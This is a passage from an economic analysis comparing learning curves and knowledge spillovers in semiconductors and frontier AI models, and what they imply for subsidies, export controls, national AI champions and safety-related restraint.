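The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. If the cumulative number of tokens served grew 16-fold over the same period, or four doublings, the implied learning rate would be about 33 percent. That rate would rest on industry-wide totals, like the old 28 percent figure for chips, and prices could have fallen just as far even if no lab had learned anything from serving users.

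Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They measured how the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests changed between April 2024 and November 2025, counting all the tokens each model used. Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It fell much more slowly when they included all models, which may partly explain the slower fall in the OECD index.

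They reason that competition should keep the price of an open-weight model close to cost, because anyone with suitable hardware can run one. They took the fall in open-weight prices and removed the part due to cheaper hardware, which left an improvement of about three times a year. They attribute this to better algorithms. Prices for proprietary models fell somewhat faster, and they interpret the difference as a fall in profit margins.

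The threefold improvement is not a learning rate either, because it includes better training data, distillation and more efficient model designs, whether they came from a lab's own experience, deliberate research or a competitor. To isolate the effect of experience, economists would need each lab's costs and output over time. Irwin and Klenow could infer costs from market shares because DRAMs of the same type were nearly interchangeable. AI models differ much more, which makes that inference harder. For example, Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that a million output tokens cost $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 on MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

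### How knowledge spreads between labs

Published research is one way knowledge spreads between AI labs. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared by all developers made computing power 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of the period they studied. This gain includes ideas from both universities and competing labs. Leading labs can also learn from followers. In March 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI published a technique that reportedly made training about 25 percent more efficient, and any American lab could adopt it.

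Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) estimates that hiring workers with AI skills from other firms raises productivity two to three times as much as hiring other information technology workers. The study covers firms in general rather than AI labs. Its estimate does not directly measure a market failure, since a new employer may pay for the knowledge through higher wages.

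Anyone can download an open-weight model and build on it, so these models spread the finished product as well as know-how. The nearest equivalent in chipmaking would be a company that gave away its chips and the means to copy them. Developers choose to share these models, so the spillover could shrink if they stop. Goujon and colleagues note that some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences.

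Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can transfer abilities without the original developer's consent. If a follower buys 10 billion tokens of output at $25 per million, it pays $250,000 for training data from a model that cost $5 billion to develop. The follower still needs the computing power to train its own model, which may not gain all of the original's abilities.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. It concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice. Goujon and colleagues are more cautious, saying it will remain hard to judge how much of that progress depends on American inputs without better information on who uses American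 models and computing power.

### How far behind the followers are

The time followers take to match a leading model gives a rough idea of how long its developer can benefit from being ahead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures this gap with both public and unpublished tests. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap had appeared to be only about two months.

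Later assessments found shorter gaps in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a similar method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) instead used a single index of test scores to find when a proprietary model first matched each open-weight model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured only cybersecurity skills.

| Open-weight model | Assessment | Ability | Time behind the frontier |
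|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months at release |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months at release |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka, December 2026 | General | 177 days |

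All of these models are Chinese except Amazon's. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released it in November, and its lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

The fall from eight months to three may be partly due to the change of test. The gap also varies by skill. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

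Some Chinese developers expect to fall further behind because they lack computing power. In January 2026, several of them warned of a widening gap with the United States. In May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that Chinese developers were far from being able to train models as large as the biggest American ones. The lags measured since then do not show the gap widening. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open-weight models took to catch up halved with each successive era of AI development. But if the frontier advances faster, the difference in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. These comparisons may also miss stronger models that labs have kept private.

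Even a short lead can be valuable. A lab that processes 20 trillion tokens a day serves almost 1.9 × 10^15 in 93 days. To recover $5 billion in that time, it must earn about $2.70 per million tokens above its serving costs. After that, it may keep many of its customers, but an open-weight competitor limits what it can charge.

How quickly followers catch up depends on their own research and their purchases of better chips as well as on spillovers, so a short lag does not prove that spillovers are large.

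### Does one model help a lab build the next?

If know-how carried over strongly and stayed inside the lab, the same developers should remain ahead. The OECD tracks the best performance available at each price and finds that developers stay on this frontier for only a few months at a time. The number of developers on the frontier rose from two to eight over three years. Large fixed costs have not kept new firms out either, as the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026.

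However, a cheap model of modest ability can be on the OECD's frontier, so turnover there is weak evidence of who builds the most capable models. According to Goujon and colleagues, American developers have made every model since 2023 that raised the top score on Epoch AI's index of general ability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top position, with Google close behind. Individual models lose the lead quickly, but a small group of labs keeps producing their successors. Carryover could explain this, but so could these labs' better access to computing power.

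AI may also create a form of carryover that memory chips did not have. Goujon and colleagues report that frontier labs have begun using their models to speed up the development of the next ones. A lab with a better model could then improve faster and extend its lead. For this to happen, AI only needs to make researchers faster, not replace them. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate that work, but this does not rule out a large speed-up.

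A lab that keeps its best model private alone benefits from this advantage. If it sells access, competitors may be able to use the model in their own research. OECD economists warn that selective access could strengthen existing leaders, and cite Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos models to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons. Leads have been short in the past few years, but they may not stay short if AI takes over more of the research.

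The table sets these findings beside the estimates for chips.

| | DRAM | Foundries | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fixed costs | Plants and chip development | Plants and process development | Research, experiments and training |
| Main cost of one more unit | Processing wafers, including failed chips | Processing wafers | Chips and electricity to compute each token |
| Source of experience | Chips made | Wafers made | User data, training runs and earlier models |
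| Learning rate | 20% on average | 22.3% | No estimate found |
| Spillovers (own unit = 1) | 0.28 from domestic firms, 0.32 from foreign firms | 0.14 from foreign output | No estimate found; best open-weight models about 2–8 months behind in 2026 |
| Carryover | In two of seven cases | A unit of the foundry's other technologies counts as 0.18 | No estimate found; labs use current models to help build the next |

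## Do these economics justify intervention in chips or AI?

Governments now have more tools than the subsidies and tariffs studied in 1980s trade theory. Bown and Wang also list export controls, foreign investment screening and merger reviews. Each tool needs its own justification, because a learning curve that supports paying for shared research may not justify subsidising a factory or an AI lab.

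### Shared research: Sematech

In 1987 the US government and 14 American chipmakers formed Sematech, a research consortium meant to improve American manufacturing methods after Japan's rise. The Department of Defense paid just under half of the consortium's budget of about $200 million a year. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and sent engineers to a shared site in Texas. Foreign-owned firms could not join.

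The case for this subsidy rests on spillovers. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, described two things the consortium might have done. It might have committed firms to research they would otherwise neglect because it also helps their rivals. Public money could be necessary to keep firms in the consortium, since each would prefer to let the others pay for this research. Or it might have let members share experiments they had been duplicating, which firms have every reason to do even without a subsidy. Commitment could have raised members' research spending by up to $100 million a year, while sharing would have lowered it.

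Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members with other American chip firms between 1970 and 1993, and found that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. They estimated the saving at about $300 million in 1991, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. This supports the sharing explanation. If members saved that much after paying their dues, they could have covered the government's $100 million and still saved money. In 1994 Sematech announced that it would give up the defence subsidy by 1997.

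All four main estimates of the effect are at least 2.6 standard errors from zero, so the National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* understates their statistical strength when it calls the effect small and only marginally significant. A more serious weakness is that the data include only six of the 14 founding members. The comparison also cannot measure how Sematech affected firms outside it. By 1991 more than half its budget went to projects with equipment makers, which could eventually sell the improved machines to anyone. Such spillovers could justify a subsidy even if members spent less on their own research.

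The productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether the programme was worth its cost. American chipmakers did recover after 1987, but the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and memory chips had become less important.

### Subsidies for production

Governments have supported chipmaking almost everywhere it has developed. Goldberg and colleagues report that the American military bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits made in 1965 and required its contractors to share technology. In Taiwan, a public research body built a pilot plant with the American company RCA, then transferred the technology to new firms, including TSMC. South Korea's government paid for most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor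 Industry* (2024) reports that the average chip-producing country or region spent about $12.8 billion on support between 2010 and 2022.

This history does not show that subsidies were enough. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Korea's three big electronics groups made 22 technology agreements with foreign firms in three years. China subsidised chips for decades without comparable access to foreign technology, and it did not reach the frontier. The history also cannot show how the successful countries would have fared without support, since nearly all of them provided it.

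Goldberg and colleagues also conclude that China's subsidies are not unusually large for the size of its market. Their policy database misses much of the support from Chinese local governments, but a separate estimate based on production costs supports the same conclusion. A model from the International Monetary Fund, in *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors* (Rotunno, Ruta and Verma, 2026), gives a less favourable picture. The paper estimates subsidies for goods of all kinds and simulates their long-run effects on trade. Its "strategic" sectors include electronics, pharmaceuticals and machinery.

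| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average subsidy as a share of value added, 2015–23 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Change in strategic exports if it alone changes its subsidies | About +12% | About +2% | About +2% |

China's effect is larger partly because it subsidizes sectors with stronger scale economies. As those sectors expand, their costs fall, which raises exports further. But when all countries' subsidies change together, world income falls. Wages rise on average, but by less than the subsidies cost taxpayers. Adding the tariffs that the United States and China have imposed since 2018 brings the loss to 0.3 percent of world income.

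These results apply to the subsidies governments actually chose, which may not go to the sectors with the largest spillovers. Rotunno and colleagues had to infer the amounts from the number of subsidy measures and left out tax breaks and cheap loans. They also assumed perfect competition, so their model, like Baldwin and Krugman's simulation, cannot show whether a country gains by capturing profits from foreign firms.

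### TSMC's plants in Arizona

Krugman could not find high profits in subsidised industries in 1984, but TSMC now earns them. It reported an operating margin of 60.3 percent on quarterly revenue of $40.2 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Entry is also slow. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume.

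But a subsidy shifts profits only if the foreign leader retreats, and TSMC is expanding. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and is building 13 plants in Taiwan. America has instead attracted investment from TSMC, whose planned spending in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. Profits from the Arizona plants go to TSMC's shareholders, so the profit-shifting argument, which applies to domestically owned firms, does not justify American support for them. Any national gain must come from taxes, wages, spillovers to local firms or a safer supply of chips.

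TSMC's first Arizona plant has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. If so, TSMC can transfer much of its know-how abroad, and a host country can get working factories without repeating all of the learning. American firms do not necessarily acquire that knowledge, however. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the second plant should begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, and that work on the fifth began on 4 December 2026.

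Spreading production out still raises TSMC's costs, even with good yields. TSMC expects its new foreign plants, including those in Japan and Germany, to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. At its mid-2026 revenue, that is about $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion a quarter. The American operation is still profitable. TrendForce, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, puts TSMC's income from it at NT$14.6 billion, or about $460 million, in the second quarter.

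It is hard to say how much of this investment resulted from subsidies. TSMC chose Arizona two years before the CHIPS Act. The company attributes its latest $100 billion to demand from American customers, while the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes it to a trade deal with Taiwan.

### When a subsidy race helps and when it wastes money

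A government that subsidises chips has little reason to count the benefits to foreign firms. In the earlier example of 18 DRAM makers, each chip saved other firms $5.10, but only $1.50 of this stayed in the country that paid the subsidy. A government acting alone would therefore offer up to $1.50 per chip, when $5.10 would be best for the world. Competition between governments does some good if it pushes subsidies up towards $5.10, but wastes money if it pushes them higher.

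A race to capture profits is different because one country's gain is another's loss. If both countries subsidize their firms, both can end up worse off, as in Krugman's aircraft example. But when a few firms have been restricting output to keep prices high, subsidies that lead them to produce more can raise world income, even though the exporting countries lose.

A race can also split production between too many plants. Suppose one foundry could make 100 units, but subsidies divide them equally between two countries. If a foundry gains 0.14 times as much experience from a foreign unit as from one of its own, as Goldberg and colleagues estimate, each foundry has the equivalent of 57 units of experience instead of 100. At their learning rate of 22.3 percent, each foundry's costs are about 23 percent higher, and the world has paid for two plants instead of one. More competition or a safer supply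 might justify the extra cost, but learning alone is a reason to concentrate production.

### Export controls can protect the other side's chipmakers

American export controls are meant to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The case for them is mainly military, but they also affect trade. In Krugman's model of protection, a government closes its market so that its own firm sells more, learns more and eventually exports. When the United States blocks sales of AI chips to China, it closes the Chinese market to those chips, much as Chinese protection would.

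Sales figures from 2026 fit the first part of this mechanism. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that sanctions gave SMIC, China's largest foundry, a captive market for AI chips. Its plants ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter, its profit nearly tripled, and it raised prices. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter.

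There is less evidence for the rest of Krugman's mechanism. Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of SMIC's third-quarter revenue, so protection at home has not yet made it a major exporter. The mechanism also requires the foreign firm to lose sales and fall behind on costs, but TSMC earns about 13 times as much revenue as SMIC and expected to grow by more than 40 percent in 2026.

Higher revenue also doesn't prove that SMIC is learning faster, since a shortage raises revenue too. A Huawei phone processor made by SMIC is better evidence. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown that found more densely packed circuits than before, but still much lower efficiency than leading foreign chips. The memory maker CXMT does report rising yields and lower unit costs. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports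 that CXMT's third-quarter revenue was about seven times that of a year earlier. But a worldwide DRAM shortage had pushed up prices, so export controls cannot explain all of that growth.

The restrictions affect Chinese AI labs before Chinese chipmakers can replace the missing chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, identify SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Controls on manufacturing equipment help keep that capacity scarce and cut SMIC off from suppliers that carry knowledge between foundries. Controls on chips work against this by giving SMIC more customers to learn from, although the equipment controls limit what it can make for them.

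Past export restrictions encouraged Chinese research. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared goods restricted by a 2007 American rule on products with military uses with similar goods that narrowly avoided the list. Affected Chinese firms imported less but increased research spending by 49.1 percent and patenting by 41.3 percent. More patents do not guarantee competitive chips, particularly when the best equipment is unavailable.

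In *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) modelled policies that deliberately lower a foreign industry's productivity. For semiconductors, they found that partial sabotage lowers American real income, while comprehensive sabotage raises it. This may be because a weakened foreign industry still supplies buyers, but at higher prices, whereas destroying the industry moves production elsewhere. SMIC's growth suggests that the actual controls are closer to the partial case. A government might accept the loss of income to slow a military rival, but it should then count that loss as a cost of security policy.

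### National champions or a shared model for AI

A government that funds a national AI champion is betting that frontier AI will produce lasting profits and that its own firm can capture some of them. The evidence so far is discouraging. Anthropic expected to keep about 5 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the same quarter that TSMC kept 60 percent, and then to return to losses. Open-weight competitors also trail frontier models by only months.

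Supporters of a national champion can answer that a learning curve predicts early losses, so a country that waits for proof of profits could enter too late. But a subsidy may already be too late to deter rivals, since the largest American technology firms are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In Krugman's aircraft example, if Boeing had already committed to producing, Airbus would earn only 5 with a subsidy of 10, so Europe would lose 5 overall instead of gaining 100.

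Network effects complicate the choice. They arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, for example because developers write more compatible software. Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, added them to a strategic trade model with one firm in each of two countries. Both firms sell in the home country. Each government can subsidise its own firm's research, and the home government can also tax the foreign firm's sales. The price buyers will pay for a firm's product is

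price = base value + quality − (1 − *b*) × own output − *m* × rival's output

A higher *b* means stronger network effects, so extra sales reduce the price less. A higher *m* means the products are closer substitutes. Buyers ignore the benefit they bring to other users, so they buy too little without intervention. A research subsidy can help correct this.

But subsidies also take customers from the rival, and each government raises its subsidy when the other does. In the simulations, when network effects are weak and the products are moderately close substitutes, the exporting country ends up worse off than if neither government had intervened, even though its subsidy is its best response to the other country's policy. The home country gains, but by less than the exporter loses. With stronger network effects, the two countries' combined welfare can rise, and both can gain if the products are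 also very different or complement each other.

AI models that do the same tasks are substitutes, so a race to subsidise similar chatbots looks more like the harmful case. Supporting models for different languages or specialised uses looks more promising. But Hashimzade and Sun chose their numbers for illustration, and their economic model assumes that both firms already exist. A country without a frontier lab would also have to pay to create one.

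Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that advantages last, which suggests a cheaper option in which several countries jointly fund an open-weight model that stays somewhat behind the frontier. Such a project is sometimes called an "Airbus for AI", although Airbus sells its aircraft and an open-weight developer gives its model away. Its purpose would be to spread knowledge and limit what leading labs can charge. If ten countries split the $5 billion development cost in the earlier example equally, each would pay $500 million. The total could be lower for a model behind the frontier, because its developers could use published research.

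The main objection is that companies already give such models away. In December 2026 the best of these was only about three months behind, and a public project that matched it would add little. The project would be more useful as insurance, in case Chinese and American companies stop releasing their models or tighten the licences. The partners would have to agree quickly on new versions and keep paying for them, and users would still need chips to run the model.

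The OECD's alternative is to keep AI markets contestable, so that new developers can enter and customers can leave. Governments could make it easier to switch providers, or stop cloud companies from favouring their own models. They would not have to pick a winner or know whether labs compete on price or quantity. But if most learning stays inside each lab, more entrants may duplicate spending and leave each lab with less experience. This risk is hard to weigh because there is no estimate of how labs learn, but a rule that helps customers switch is easier to reverse than support for a national champion.

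### Resilience, security and safety

Some reasons to intervene would remain even if chipmakers learned nothing from experience. Taiwan makes about 59 percent of the world's outsourced wafers, so a war or earthquake there could stop production in many other industries. A chipmaker that builds a backup plant elsewhere bears the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the plant costs an extra $1 billion a year and would prevent $50 billion of losses in a crisis. It is worth having if the chance of a crisis is above 2 percent a year.

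This argument can also favour stockpiles or plants in friendly countries over domestic production. Arizona's factories provide only partial insurance for now, because advanced processors also need packaging, the step that joins several chips into one working part. GeekRadar reports that early construction of TSMC's first Arizona packaging plant began only in 2026.

Security arguments need a different test. If export controls are meant to slow an adversary's weapons development or cyberattacks, a government should weigh the delay they cause against their drawbacks, including any help they give the adversary's chipmakers. The controls' effect on American firms' profits is a separate matter.

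A firm that learns from production should expand early, even at a loss, but safety can be a reason to do the opposite. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate a few days later, although he criticised OpenAI's suggested measure of capability.

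In the earlier spillover example, a unit with a dynamic marginal cost of $5 for the industry was worth producing at a price of $6. If it also creates $2 of expected harm to the public, its full cost is $7 and it is no longer worth producing. A subsidy for faster expansion would then encourage production that costs more than it is worth, while a subsidy for testing and safeguards could reduce the harm.
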